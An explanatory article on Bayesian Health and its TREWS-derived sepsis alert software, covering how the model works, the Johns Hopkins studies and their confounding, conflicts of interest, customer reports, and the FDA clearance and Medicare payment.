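# Suchi Saria, Bayesian Health and the commercial use of AI to detect sepsis in hospitals

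## What is Bayesian Health, and how did Suchi Saria come to found it?

Bayesian Health is a New York company that sells hospitals software for spotting patients who are getting worse. Its main product reads each patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of vital signs, test results, treatments and notes. It warns doctors and nurses when the data point to sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Suchi Saria, a machine learning professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, founded and runs the company. The software grew out of a Johns Hopkins system called the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Studies from 2022 linked prompt responses to TREWS alerts with fewer deaths. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a version of the software for sale, and in September Bayesian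 Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older Americans, had approved an extra payment for it.

### Sepsis, and why hospitals miss it

In sepsis, the reaction to an infection spreads through the body and starts to damage it. Blood vessels leak and blood flow is impaired (Medical Xpress, 2015), and in the worst cases organs fail. At least 1.7 million adults in the United States develop sepsis each year, according to federal figures that Cleveland Clinic (2025) quotes. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Early-Warning Algorithm Targeting Sepsis Deployed at Johns Hopkins* (2019) puts deaths at about 270,000 a year. Antibiotics work well if doctors start them early enough. Bayesian Health, which sells a product for detecting sepsis, cites a study in which each hour of delay cut survival by as much as 7.6 percent.

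Sepsis is hard to notice in time. Fever and confusion are typical signs, but MedTech Dive notes that they are also common in other conditions, and the mix of symptoms varies with the patient's history. Doctors diagnose sepsis by combining evidence from an examination, laboratory tests and imaging, but someone has to suspect it before any of that begins.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or information about a particular patient while they decide on care. Older sepsis alerts are a simple kind that apply a fixed rule to the patient's record. A common rule triggers an alert when the record shows a sign of organ dysfunction plus any two of fever, fast heartbeat, rapid breathing and a high white blood cell count, but many other illnesses produce that combination. Katharine Henry, a graduate student of Saria's who helped create TREWS, estimated in 2019 that about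 one in ten such alerts was correct, compared with one in every two or three from TREWS.

That is a developer's estimate of a rival method, but clinicians also preferred TREWS. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital that had switched from the old rule to TREWS, and all 20 favored the change. One physician called the earlier alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test (a blood test that helps to show whether tissues are short of oxygen), even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

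Part of the trouble is that sepsis is uncommon, even among hospital patients. It occurred in about 3 percent of encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) in the study that the FDA (2026) reviewed before clearing the product. Suppose an alert catches 80 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and also goes off for 10 percent of encounters without sepsis. Among 1,000 encounters, 30 of them with sepsis, it would catch 24 cases and raise 97 false alarms. Only 24 of the 121 alerts would be right, so the positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alerts that are correct) would be about 20 percent. Halving the false alarms would raise the PPV to about 33 percent, while catching all 30 cases would raise it only to about 24 percent.

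A model can also seem more useful than it is because a patient's record partly reflects what clinicians already think. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, and the model can pick up that order from the record. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a paper from October 2026, describes this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the largest American supplier of EHRs. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases. The figure fell to 63 percent with only the data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. A warning is of little use once the doctor has already thought of sepsis, so reports of a model's sensitivity should include the timing of its predictions.

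### From a risk score to a hospital system

Saria took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Stanford and then worked on algorithms for "messy clinical datasets", as she told Healthcare Innovation in *Johns Hopkins Spin-Out Offers AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*. The paper that led to the company appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2015, with Henry as first author. The researchers built TREWScore, a score for the risk of septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, in which blood pressure collapses. They used the records of 16,234 patients whom Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had admitted to intensive care between 2001 and 2007. The score combined 27 factors, all from data that hospitals already collect.

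*Machine learning and artificial intelligence*, a review of applications in healthcare epidemiology, credits the group with the first score of this kind to predict septic shock hours ahead from EHR data. The method was a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long it takes until some event happens. In its usual form the model writes a patient's risk at time *t* as

risk(*t*) = baseline(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ)

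where the *x*'s are the patient's measurements (heart rate, breathing rate, white cell count and so on) and the *b*'s are weights that the researchers estimate from past patients. A measurement with a large positive weight multiplies the risk, and one with a weight of zero drops out, so fitting the model also helps to pick the measurements that matter. New readings change the *x*'s and therefore the score, which is what allows it to follow a patient over time.

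The score had an area under the curve of 0.83. This means, roughly, that a randomly chosen patient who went on to septic shock would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not 83 percent of the time. That is good enough to be useful, but the researchers tested the score on old records from the intensive care units of a single hospital, and nobody had treated a patient differently because of it.

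TREWS was the version for live use, and it covered sepsis across the hospital rather than shock in intensive care. Henry and colleagues describe a model trained on five years of records from three hospitals. It finds several types of sepsis in the data, since septic patients do not all look alike, and it adjusts for other illnesses that can produce the same abnormal readings, such as kidney failure. It also learns from what clinicians do over time. The community hospital in the interview study began using TREWS in its emergency department in November 2017 and extended it to all inpatient units from March 2018. By the spring of 2019, two hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system, Howard County General Hospital and Suburban Hospital, were using it, and three more were to follow that year.

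Saria has said publicly that she put the research into practice because a nephew died of sepsis, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Warning! Sepsis Ahead*.

### The company, its licence and its money

Accounts differ on when the company began. Johns Hopkins Medicine wrote in 2019 that Saria founded it in 2016 and that it was part of FastForward, the institution's incubator for health care startups. MedCity News' *Johns Hopkins spinoff looking to build better risk prediction tools* (2021) gives 2018, and MedTech Dive dates the start of work to turn the research into a product to 2017 or later. The 2016 date is probably right for the founding, because it comes from the earliest account and the one closest to the company, while 2018 may mark a later step. Bayesian Health certainly existed before its public debut, since HLTH's *Suchi Saria*, a speaker page for a 2019 health-industry conference,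 lists her as founder and CEO. The commercial launch came on July 12, 2021, and MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) refers to this launch when it says the company "formally launched in 2021".

By then, the software had been running in hospitals for more than three years. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Shows Johns Hopkins AI System Catches Sepsis Sooner*, Bayesian Health led the installation at all five hospitals in the 2022 studies, and the team worked with Epic and Cerner, the two largest EHR suppliers. The company was therefore installing the system while its founder's research group was studying it.

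Bayesian Health licenses its underlying technology from Johns Hopkins University, according to the company's 2021 launch release. Saria never left the university, where she holds an endowed chair, directs the AI and health lab, and has joint appointments in computer science, medicine and health policy, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Suchi Saria, MSc, PhD*. In August 2026, the NEJM AI podcast episode *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* still introduced her as both chief executive and faculty member. The interview study also lists both affiliations. This arrangement is ordinary for a university spinoff, but it means that a good part of the research on TREWS comes from people with a commercial interest in it.

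The company launched with $15 million in venture funding. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round, and Health2047 Capital Partners, Lifeforce Capital and Catalio Investments took part. Yoo and Pande (2021), in *Investing in Bayesian Health*, explained Andreessen Horowitz's decision and announced that Julie Yoo would join the board. Their post repeats the claims that sepsis was treated 1.85 hours faster and that adoption by clinicians was 89 percent. Both figures came from the company's own study, which had not yet been peer reviewed, so the post is good evidence of the investment and the pitch but not that patients did better. The launch release also claimed that the technology's accuracy was "10x higher than other solutions in the marketplace", without naming those solutions or explaining how accuracy was measured.

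It is unclear whether another round followed. Techleap's *Bayesian Health*, a database entry, lists $30.2 million in total funding: a $230,000 grant and two undated items of $15 million each. FounderNest's *Bayesian Health* lists $15.23 million and a single round, dated July 12, 2021. The totals differ by almost exactly $15 million, so Techleap appears to have counted one round twice. The grant may be the National Science Foundation small-business award that GOING International credits with helping Saria spin out the company.

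Bayesian Health has had at least one other investor. Cleveland Clinic, a large nonprofit hospital group and a customer, discloses that it has invested in the company and may profit from the technology. Healthcare Brew's *How hospitals are implementing AI into their daily operations* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the investment but declined to say how much it was, so the $15 million is a minimum.

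### What happens between a lab result and a decision

The version the FDA cleared, called the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, consists of a prediction model and a cloud-based application that opens inside the EHR. It includes no hardware. The company's summary in the FDA's file lists 115 core inputs, including the patient's history and other illnesses, the complaint that brought the patient to the emergency department, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, medications and requests for specialist consultations.

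Bayesian Health's software monitors every adult from arrival or admission until the end of the stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The company has not validated it in children, in labor and maternity units, in patients who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes or in trauma patients who are not yet stable. Sepsis ImmunoScore, an earlier FDA-authorized product from Prenosis, makes a single prediction from up to 22 inputs, after a doctor who suspects sepsis has ordered a blood culture.

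Within an hour of new data reaching the record, the model updates its estimate of the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. If the risk crosses a set threshold, a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" appears in the record. The software displays nothing below the threshold, so the absence of a flag does not mean the patient is safe.

The flag comes with a summary of the clinical factors that may have contributed to it. Henry and colleagues explain that the TREWS page listed the measurements in the model with their values and put a star beside the most important. To choose these, the software replaced one value at a time with the population average and recalculated the risk to see how much it changed. If a patient's lactate was high, for example, and substituting an average lactate made the predicted risk drop sharply, lactate got a star. The starred measurements were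 the ones that most affected the predicted risk, not necessarily what was making the patient ill. Saria told Healthcare Innovation that seeing the indicators makes it easy for clinicians to find the next step. The interviews suggest this feature mattered less, because the doctors and nurses had little time to explore it and most did not understand how the model worked, but they used the system anyway.

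The clinician then evaluates the patient and acts. In TREWS, a doctor or other provider could confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. Nurses had their own assessment section. In a third section, for treatment, the system prompted providers toward steps such as blood cultures and antibiotics, and only providers could place orders. The software does not diagnose or treat anyone by itself, and under the FDA's terms, clinicians should not rely on the flag alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

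At the community hospital, the developers deliberately made the warning come later. After feedback from clinicians, they had the system wait for an indicator of organ dysfunction before alerting. They reasoned that doctors want to check a warning against something they can see in the patient. If the alert comes before there is anything to see, doctors may reject it and trust the next one less. Waiting loses time, and it meant that the system there did not warn doctors before the organs showed any strain, though it could still alert a busy doctor who had not yet put the signs together.

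### Hospitals and modules

The technology came from Johns Hopkins, which licenses it and also uses it. Cleveland Clinic is the largest documented outside customer. It tried the sepsis software at two hospitals, had it running at thirteen by September 2025 and planned to extend it across its hospitals in Ohio and Florida. The two organizations have also agreed to develop more modules together. Rohit Chandra, Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer, told Healthcare Brew that a tool the Clinic built alone would serve only the Clinic, and that it wants to influence the rest of the industry. That ambition, and the investment behind it, give Cleveland Clinic a stake in the good results it reports from its pilots.

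MemorialCare, a health system in California, uses the sepsis tool. It began by installing the tool and redesigning clinical work at the same time. James Leo, a chief medical officer at MemorialCare, told MedCity News that Bayesian Health's staff met with people from the emergency departments, inpatient units, intensive care and the quality team, and that the clinicians approved the new workflows before the system went live. University of Rochester Medicine also uses the tool, though much less is public about its rollout.

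In May 2026 Mayo Clinic announced a module, developed jointly with Bayesian Health, that finds hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports people with serious illness. The module uses more than 300 variables, including pain scores and medications, according to the Center to Advance Palliative Care's *How Mayo Clinic Adopted an Innovative AI Tool for Palliative Care Utilization*. Mayo's Department of Medicine led the clinical development and validation, and Bayesian Health helped build the model into the EHR.

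Mayo reports that in a randomized trial of an earlier version of the program at Mayo, timely palliative care referrals rose by 44 percent and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25 percent. The trial supports the idea behind the palliative care module but is not evidence about the sepsis software. Mayo, too, discloses a financial interest.

The rest of the product range is less clear. At its 2021 launch, the company named four modules: sepsis, general clinical deterioration, pressure injuries (bedsores) and transitions of care (handovers when a patient moves from one setting to another). MedCity News reported the same month that all but the sepsis module were still in development. In February 2025, Diagnostics World (2025) reported that Saria described the platform as predicting sepsis, deterioration and pressure injuries and working with all major record systems. The company's May 2026 announcement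 adds respiratory failure and cardiac events. The company had earlier worked with the University of Washington on forecasting respiratory failure in COVID patients. The FDA's clearance covers only the sepsis flag.

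## Do patients do better when hospitals use the system?

Patients whose clinicians responded quickly to a TREWS alert were less likely to die. However, no published study compares sepsis deaths in hospitals with and without the software. The main evidence comes from two July 2022 *Nature Medicine* papers on the five Johns Hopkins hospitals that used TREWS. Roy Adams of Johns Hopkins was first author of the paper on deaths, and Katharine Henry was first author of the other, which covers how clinicians used the alerts and how soon they ordered antibiotics. In both studies, researchers observed what clinicians chose to do while using the live system, and did not randomly assign patients to have an alert or go without one.

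### Deaths after a prompt response

TREWS monitored 590,736 patients during the mortality study. Adams and colleagues analyzed 6,877 of them, all of whom had sepsis and an alert that appeared before antibiotics began. This restriction is sensible because an alert cannot speed up treatment that has already started. The researchers compared patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed later or never answered.

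*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with prompt confirmation (95 percent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 percent (9.4 to 27.0). These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays. The confidence intervals show how much chance could have shifted each figure. Among patients the system had also marked as high risk, mortality was 4.5 percentage points lower, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

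The published differences, 3.3 percentage points in absolute terms and 18.7 percent in relative terms, imply that about 17.6 of every 100 patients in the comparison group died, against 14.3 of every 100 with prompt confirmation. That is about one fewer death for every 30 patients, with a confidence interval from one in 20 to one in 59. Because sepsis is so common, this would be a large benefit if the prompt response caused it.

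### Other explanations for the difference

All 6,877 patients were in hospitals running TREWS, and the alert went off for each of them. The two groups differed in what clinicians did next, which depends partly on the patient. Clinicians can easily confirm and treat sepsis in someone with a fever, low blood pressure and an obvious infection. They take longer to diagnose a confused patient with failing kidneys and several possible illnesses, who may also be more likely to die whatever the software does. A crowded night shift could delay both the response to the alert and the rest of a patient's care.

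In the adoption study, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert for a patient with sepsis if key symptoms were missing or if the patient was more severely ill overall. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and overnight. Some patients in the mortality study's comparison group were probably there for these reasons.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 12 percent of typical sepsis patients die and 22 percent of atypical ones, and that the alert helps nobody. Clinicians promptly confirm 1,000 alerts, 700 of them for typical patients, and 150 of these patients die (84 typical and 66 atypical). Another 1,000 alerts, 400 of them for typical patients, are not promptly confirmed, and 180 of these patients die (48 typical and 132 atypical). Mortality is three percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, close to the real result, only because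 more of those patients were typical.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how severe their illness was. In effect, this compares typical patients with each other and atypical patients with each other, which would remove the false benefit in the example. But adjustment only works for differences that are in the record. The record may not show that a patient looked worse to the doctor at the bedside than the measurements would lead one to expect, that the family had asked for comfort care, or that the nurse had too many patients that night.

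The E-value is a standard measure of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a relative fall of 18.7 percent, it is about 1.8 (a derived figure). A factor that was 1.8 times as common among patients without prompt confirmation, and that raised the risk of death 1.8 times, could account for the whole difference after adjustment, but a factor weaker on both counts could not. A hidden factor that strong would be substantial, but not implausible in a hospital. Bias could also make the study understate the benefit, if doctors respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

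Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias, because whether clinicians confirm an alert promptly may depend on the course of the illness, the clarity of the diagnosis and staffing. Of the three non-randomized studies in their review, they judged this one the least protected against confounding. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, rated its analysis at high risk of bias, using a checklist meant for prediction models.

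The 3.3-point difference would not measure the effect of buying the software even if prompt responses caused all of it. Some patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly would have been treated promptly anyway, by a doctor who had already noticed the infection. The software helps only patients whose care the alert speeds up, and the study does not show how many there were.

A better comparison was possible in principle, because the five hospitals switched TREWS on at different times between April 2018 and May 2019. Taj and colleagues describe a study that used a similar staggered rollout to evaluate a different warning system, for general deterioration, at 19 American hospitals. Researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold where the program was running with 28,462 that reached it where the program had not yet started. Mortality within 30 days was 16 percent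 lower with the program. This study compares having a system with not having one, although confounding is still possible because hospitals that go first may be better run.

Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the result. Saria owns part of Bayesian Health, and the company's license agreement with Johns Hopkins entitles her, Henry and the university to a share of revenue. The university also holds equity. The researchers disclosed these ties, and the university reviewed and approved the arrangement. Adams, first author of the mortality paper, declared no conflict in the adoption study. These ties don't make the results wrong, but they add to the case for a replication by people with no stake in the product.

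### Antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner

The adoption study ran from April 2018 to March 2020. The researchers measured the effect on treatment in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared and received antibiotics within the next 24 hours. After adjustment, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95 percent interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no clinician did.

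This figure is hard to interpret because doctors who confirm an alert have decided that the patient has sepsis, and antibiotics normally follow from that decision. The comparison group includes patients whose doctors dismissed the alert and so had less reason to order antibiotics. Confirmation may therefore reflect a decision to treat as much as cause one. The researchers also compared patients by whether a clinician had evaluated the alert within three hours, regardless of whether they confirmed or dismissed it. The gain was then 1.12 hours (0.87 to 1.30). This is the better estimate of the effect of engaging with the alert, though busy shifts and difficult cases could still explain part of the gain.

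### What "89 percent adoption" means

The adoption figure, 89 percent, is the share of alerts that a clinician ever evaluated. Henry and colleagues report in their interview paper that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts across 469,419 screened encounters. Clinicians evaluated 53 percent of the alerts within an hour, another 20 percent in the next two hours, and 16 percent after that. They never evaluated the remaining 11 percent. The 73 percent evaluated within three hours is the more useful figure because the argument for the system depends on speed.

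Clinicians who evaluated an alert could confirm or reject sepsis. They confirmed it in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated, or about 34 percent of all alerts. The company's statement that doctors confirmed one case in three is based on this figure.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* described the 89 percent of alerts that got a response as an adoption rate "by physicians and nurses", which wrongly suggests that 89 percent of staff used the tool. It compared this with 10 percent for older systems, but Henry and colleagues report that users of other systems typically respond to between 6 and 45 percent of alerts. TREWS still did much better, and getting busy clinicians to answer nine alerts in ten is an achievement.

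The 38 percent reflects clinicians' opinions at the time, so it is not quite a positive predictive value (PPV). The researchers also later checked the records against fixed criteria for sepsis, which 9,805 encounters met. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these, a sensitivity of 82 percent. Dividing 8,033 by the 31,591 alerts gives a PPV of about 25 percent (derived), so roughly three alerts in four were for patients who did not meet the criteria. Al-Juhani and colleagues put the PPV at around 20 percent. The 38, 25 and 20 percent figures are all better than the one in ten that Henry estimated for the older rule, but the last two are below the one in two or three that Henry gave for TREWS in 2019.

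About half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who did not meet the retrospective criteria for sepsis. Sepsis has no definitive test, so some of these patients may still have had it. Others may have received antibiotics they did not need. The researchers said they could not measure overprescribing and left it to future work, so the studies provide more evidence about the system's benefits than its harms.

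The 82 percent also includes patients who were already being treated. Only 3,775 of the 9,805 sepsis encounters, or 38 percent, entered the antibiotic analysis. That analysis excluded some patients for reasons other than late alerts, so 38 percent is not the sensitivity before treatment. But the share of cases in which TREWS could have given the doctor new information was clearly below 82 percent.

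### How the results have been retold

The company's 2022 announcement, published in MLO as *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results that associate lives saved*, covers 764,707 patient encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis. The mortality comparison used 6,877 patients, equal to less than 1 percent of all the encounters and about 39 percent of those with sepsis. The announcement also describes "three large, prospective multisite cohort studies", but the third appears to be the interview study of 20 clinicians at one hospital. The wording on deaths is more careful, referring to "associated" reductions in mortality, although the same text states that the research shows "patient lives saved".

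According to a later company summary cited by Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, patients were 18 percent less likely to die in the hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. The summary keeps the essential condition that clinicians acted in time, and it rounds the result down. But "acted on" suggests that the clinicians' action prevented deaths, which the study design cannot establish, and 18 percent sounds larger than the absolute difference of about three deaths per 100 patients.

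HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients* (2022) reported that mortality was lower when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours. Other accounts omitted that condition. By the time the FDA cleared the system, epocrates, a reference service for doctors, was reporting an "18% reduction in sepsis mortality" in use "across dozens of U.S. hospitals". The figure comes from five hospitals in one health system, and it is not a fall in those hospitals' sepsis mortality.

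Similar errors appear in the medical literature. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a "trial" that showed reduced mortality. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a 2025 review, says TREWS "led to" an 18.2 percent fall in mortality among patients who responded promptly to the alert, but clinicians responded to the alerts, and the figure was 18.7 percent. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, also from 2025, describes the comparison group as "unaddressed alerts", although clinicians had reviewed and rejected many of them. Readers who see the result in a review will often think the evidence is stronger than it is.

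### What customers report

MemorialCare is the only customer outside Johns Hopkins with a public mortality figure for the sepsis tool. James Leo told MedCity News in May 2026 that mortality is 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians respond to the tool's flag, and that the time to antibiotics halves when they respond within the first hour. He also said that adoption in the emergency department is 90 percent and that the tool is more than twice as sensitive as the previous one.

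The 3.6 points are close to the 3.3 from Johns Hopkins, a different health system. But the comparison again depends on whether clinicians engaged, so the same confounding could produce similar results in both places. The article cites no published study and includes no patient count, time period or sign of adjustment for how ill the patients were. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of replication until MemorialCare publishes the data.

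The figures Cleveland Clinic announced in 2025 are about alerts. It reported a ten-fold decrease in false alerts, 46 percent more identified cases and seven times as many cases with an alert before antibiotics. The last figure is the most relevant to patients, because those alerts could still change treatment. But it is hard to judge without the starting number, because a rise from 1 percent of cases to 7 percent and a rise from 10 percent to 70 percent are both seven-fold increases.

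Cleveland Clinic says survival has improved, but it credits several years of sepsis initiatives, including a dedicated emergency response team at its main campus. Any before-and-after comparison there would have to separate the software's effect from that of the other initiatives. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, an August 2026 review, says of such reports in general that the model may have contributed, but other improvements, existing trends and changes in the mix of patients could also explain the results.

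### Randomized trials of other systems

Taj and colleagues searched five databases up to May 31, 2026 for studies of AI decision support in live use. The mortality study was the only study of TREWS that met their criteria, and they list no randomized trial of the system. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues searched up to June 2026 for evaluations relevant to nursing, and their review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), includes no trial of TREWS either. Both reviews do report results from randomized trials of other sepsis alerts.

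| System | Design | Size | Result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department flag plus a message to a pharmacist | Randomized, one hospital | 598 patients | Median time to antibiotics 2.3 hours, against 3.0; 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 | Taj and colleagues |
| Alert on a shared emergency department screen, Thailand | Randomized by shift | 574 patients | Antibiotics within an hour for 68.4 percent, against 60.1 | Taj and colleagues |
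| Intensive care monitoring with a call to the charge nurse | Randomized | 142 patients | In-hospital mortality 12.4 points lower | Kosmidis and colleagues |
| Septic shock alert in four pediatric emergency departments | Randomized rollout | 1,331 encounters | No material effect | Kosmidis and colleagues |
| COMPOSER, two emergency departments in California | Before and after, not randomized | 6,217 patients | In-hospital mortality 1.9 points lower (0.3 to 3.5) | Taj and colleagues |

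The trials in adults support the claim that a good alert speeds up antibiotics, and TREWS probably does so too. They give much weaker evidence that alerts reduce deaths. The 12.4-point difference in death rates in the intensive care trial is very large, but with only 142 patients it amounts to about nine deaths. The COMPOSER study is the closest parallel to the work on TREWS. It compared deaths among all sepsis patients after the launch with the number a statistical model predicted without the system, so the result does not depend on which alerts clinicians chose to answer. The estimated benefit was a little over half the size of the TREWS figure. The hospitals and methods differ, so the gap is hard to interpret, but one would expect a smaller estimate from a study that counts every patient.

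Taj and colleagues had moderate certainty in the evidence that AI decision support improves the process of care, and low certainty in the evidence that it improves outcomes such as survival. The evidence for TREWS is also stronger for the process of care than for outcomes.

A randomized trial of the software would be feasible. The pediatric researchers switched on visible alerts at one site after another in random order, while the system ran silently at the rest. Researchers in Taiwan randomized 15,965 hospital patients and found that an AI warning based on heart tracings reduced deaths within 90 days from 4.3 to 3.6 percent. The mortality study had 6,877 sepsis patients. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,900 in each group (a derived figure) for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Adams and colleagues found, and more if it randomized whole wards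 or if the true effect were smaller.

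## What did the FDA and Medicare approve, and on what evidence?

The FDA judged the software substantially equivalent to a sepsis product already on the market, after an accuracy study in which the software missed one of its two targets. Medicare then agreed to pay hospitals up to $61.84 extra per case for using it, through a pathway that exempted the company from showing an improvement over existing care. Neither the FDA nor Medicare required a randomized trial or any proof that patients do better with the software.

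### Clearance by comparison

The FDA received Bayesian Health's application on March 6, 2025, and cleared the device on April 30, 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The company announced the clearance on May 12. For a 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. Its technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This is a lower standard than premarket approval, which the FDA mostly uses for the riskiest devices and which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

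The predicate was Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA authorized in April 2024 through its De Novo route for new types of device. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision, describes a product that doctors order once they suspect sepsis, much like a laboratory test. The software combines routine measurements with two blood markers of inflammation, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, and places the patient in one of four risk categories. Prenosis validated it in 746 patients.

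Under the FDA's terms, ImmunoScore is not for use as a continuous monitoring or alert system, which is what Bayesian Health sells. In its summary in the FDA file, Bayesian Health acknowledges this difference but argues that both products help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis, and that continuous monitoring of all adults raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA agreed. The category it had created for ImmunoScore covers any software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis, and it allows for alarms. The summary contains no test of the two products on the same patients, so the FDA's finding that they are equivalent does not mean that they are equally accurate or that a hospital could swap one for the other.

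The FDA cleared the software for adults in acute care. The FDA's category excludes monitoring how patients respond to treatment, so doctors should not use the software to judge whether antibiotics are working.

The FDA gave the technology a Breakthrough Device designation in 2023, Healthcare Dive reports. The designation offers faster review and more contact with the agency to devices that might improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening conditions. The FDA grants it based on a device's potential, so it is not evidence of accuracy, but the designation later made a large difference to the Medicare application.

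### In what sense it was the first

Bayesian Health calls its product the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive 510(k) clearance. This is only a regulatory first, because hospitals had used TREWS without clearance since 2017, and had also used other continuous tools such as the Epic Sepsis Model. The company acknowledges in its announcement that such tools "have historically sat outside FDA oversight". The FDA had also authorized another AI product for sepsis, ImmunoScore, two years earlier. CIDRAP's headline, *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, is easy to misread as saying that the product was the first such system in use or the first AI sepsis product the FDA authorized.

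The company also says its software is the first cleared product to flag sepsis before a clinician suspects it. The clearance allows hospitals to use the software on patients whom no clinician suspects of having sepsis, but the validation study did not measure whether flags came before suspicion. A flag counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, even if a doctor had already started antibiotics.

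CIDRAP reported that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, and the company gave Healthcare Dive a similar figure. The FDA study does not support that number, because a flag 48 hours before onset would have counted as a false alarm.

### The missed target

The study covered 7,732 consecutive encounters involving 7,298 patients at four American hospitals, including academic, urban and suburban ones. Using consecutive encounters prevents researchers from choosing the easy cases.

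They then had to establish which patients had sepsis. To save physicians from reading thousands of uneventful charts in full, a computer program first set aside the encounters that were clearly negative, using criteria for infection and organ dysfunction that infectious disease physicians had specified in advance. Physicians reviewed the remaining records without seeing the program's classification and decided whether each patient had developed sepsis and when. They also reviewed some of the encounters the program had set aside, to check for missed cases.

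The study set targets in advance for sensitivity, which the FDA summary calls positive percent agreement, and specificity, the share of encounters without sepsis that the software leaves unflagged. For each, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval had to be above 80 percent. Specificity met its target, at 89.5 percent (88.8 to 90.2). Sensitivity was 79.4 percent (74.2 to 84.6), missing its target because even the central estimate was below 80.

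The software caught 185 of the study's 233 septic encounters, but it needed to catch about 198 to meet the target (a derived figure). The shortfall is not disastrous, but the interval is wide enough that the true sensitivity could be about 75 percent, which would mean missing one septic patient in four.

According to the summary, the "totality of device performance", including the accuracy of individual flags, still supported equivalence. ImmunoScore's patients were already suspected of having sepsis, so it was more common among them, and the summary states that any comparison of the two products' flags has to account for this. This is a fair point about false alarms, which make up a larger share of flags when a disease is rare. It does not explain why the software missed more cases than planned, because rarity by itself does not lower sensitivity. The summary also includes no calculation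 of how much allowance the difference in patients justified.

A better defense is that the software runs alongside ordinary care, so doctors can still find the patients it misses, as long as they do not treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

According to the summary, performance did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or ethnicity. But the study was too small to rule out important differences. For a group with 50 septic encounters, the margin of error on sensitivity would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The company also tested how the model performs with missing and inaccurate measurements, and filed a plan for monitoring its performance after sale.

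### What a flag means

These are the study's results by encounter. Septic patients count as flagged only if they were flagged within 24 hours of onset, so some of the 48 misses may have been flagged at another time.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 185 | 48 | 233 |
| No sepsis | 784 | 6,715 | 7,499 |
| Total | 969 | 6,763 | 7,732 |

Sepsis occurred in 185 of the 969 flagged encounters (about 19 percent) and 48 of the 6,763 others (0.7 percent). The overall rate was 3 percent, so a flag raised the probability of sepsis about sixfold. That is useful for deciding whom to examine first, but about four out of five flagged encounters did not involve sepsis.

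The figure for individual flags is lower because the software can flag the same patient several times. It raised 1,895 flags, of which 221 were correct, a PPV of 11.7 percent (10.0 to 13.2). A hospital with 100 encounters a day would get about 25 flags a day, three of them correct. Some of the 1,674 incorrect flags were for patients who did have sepsis, but came more than 24 hours from its onset. An early flag could still help a doctor, so 11.7 percent may slightly understate the flags' value.

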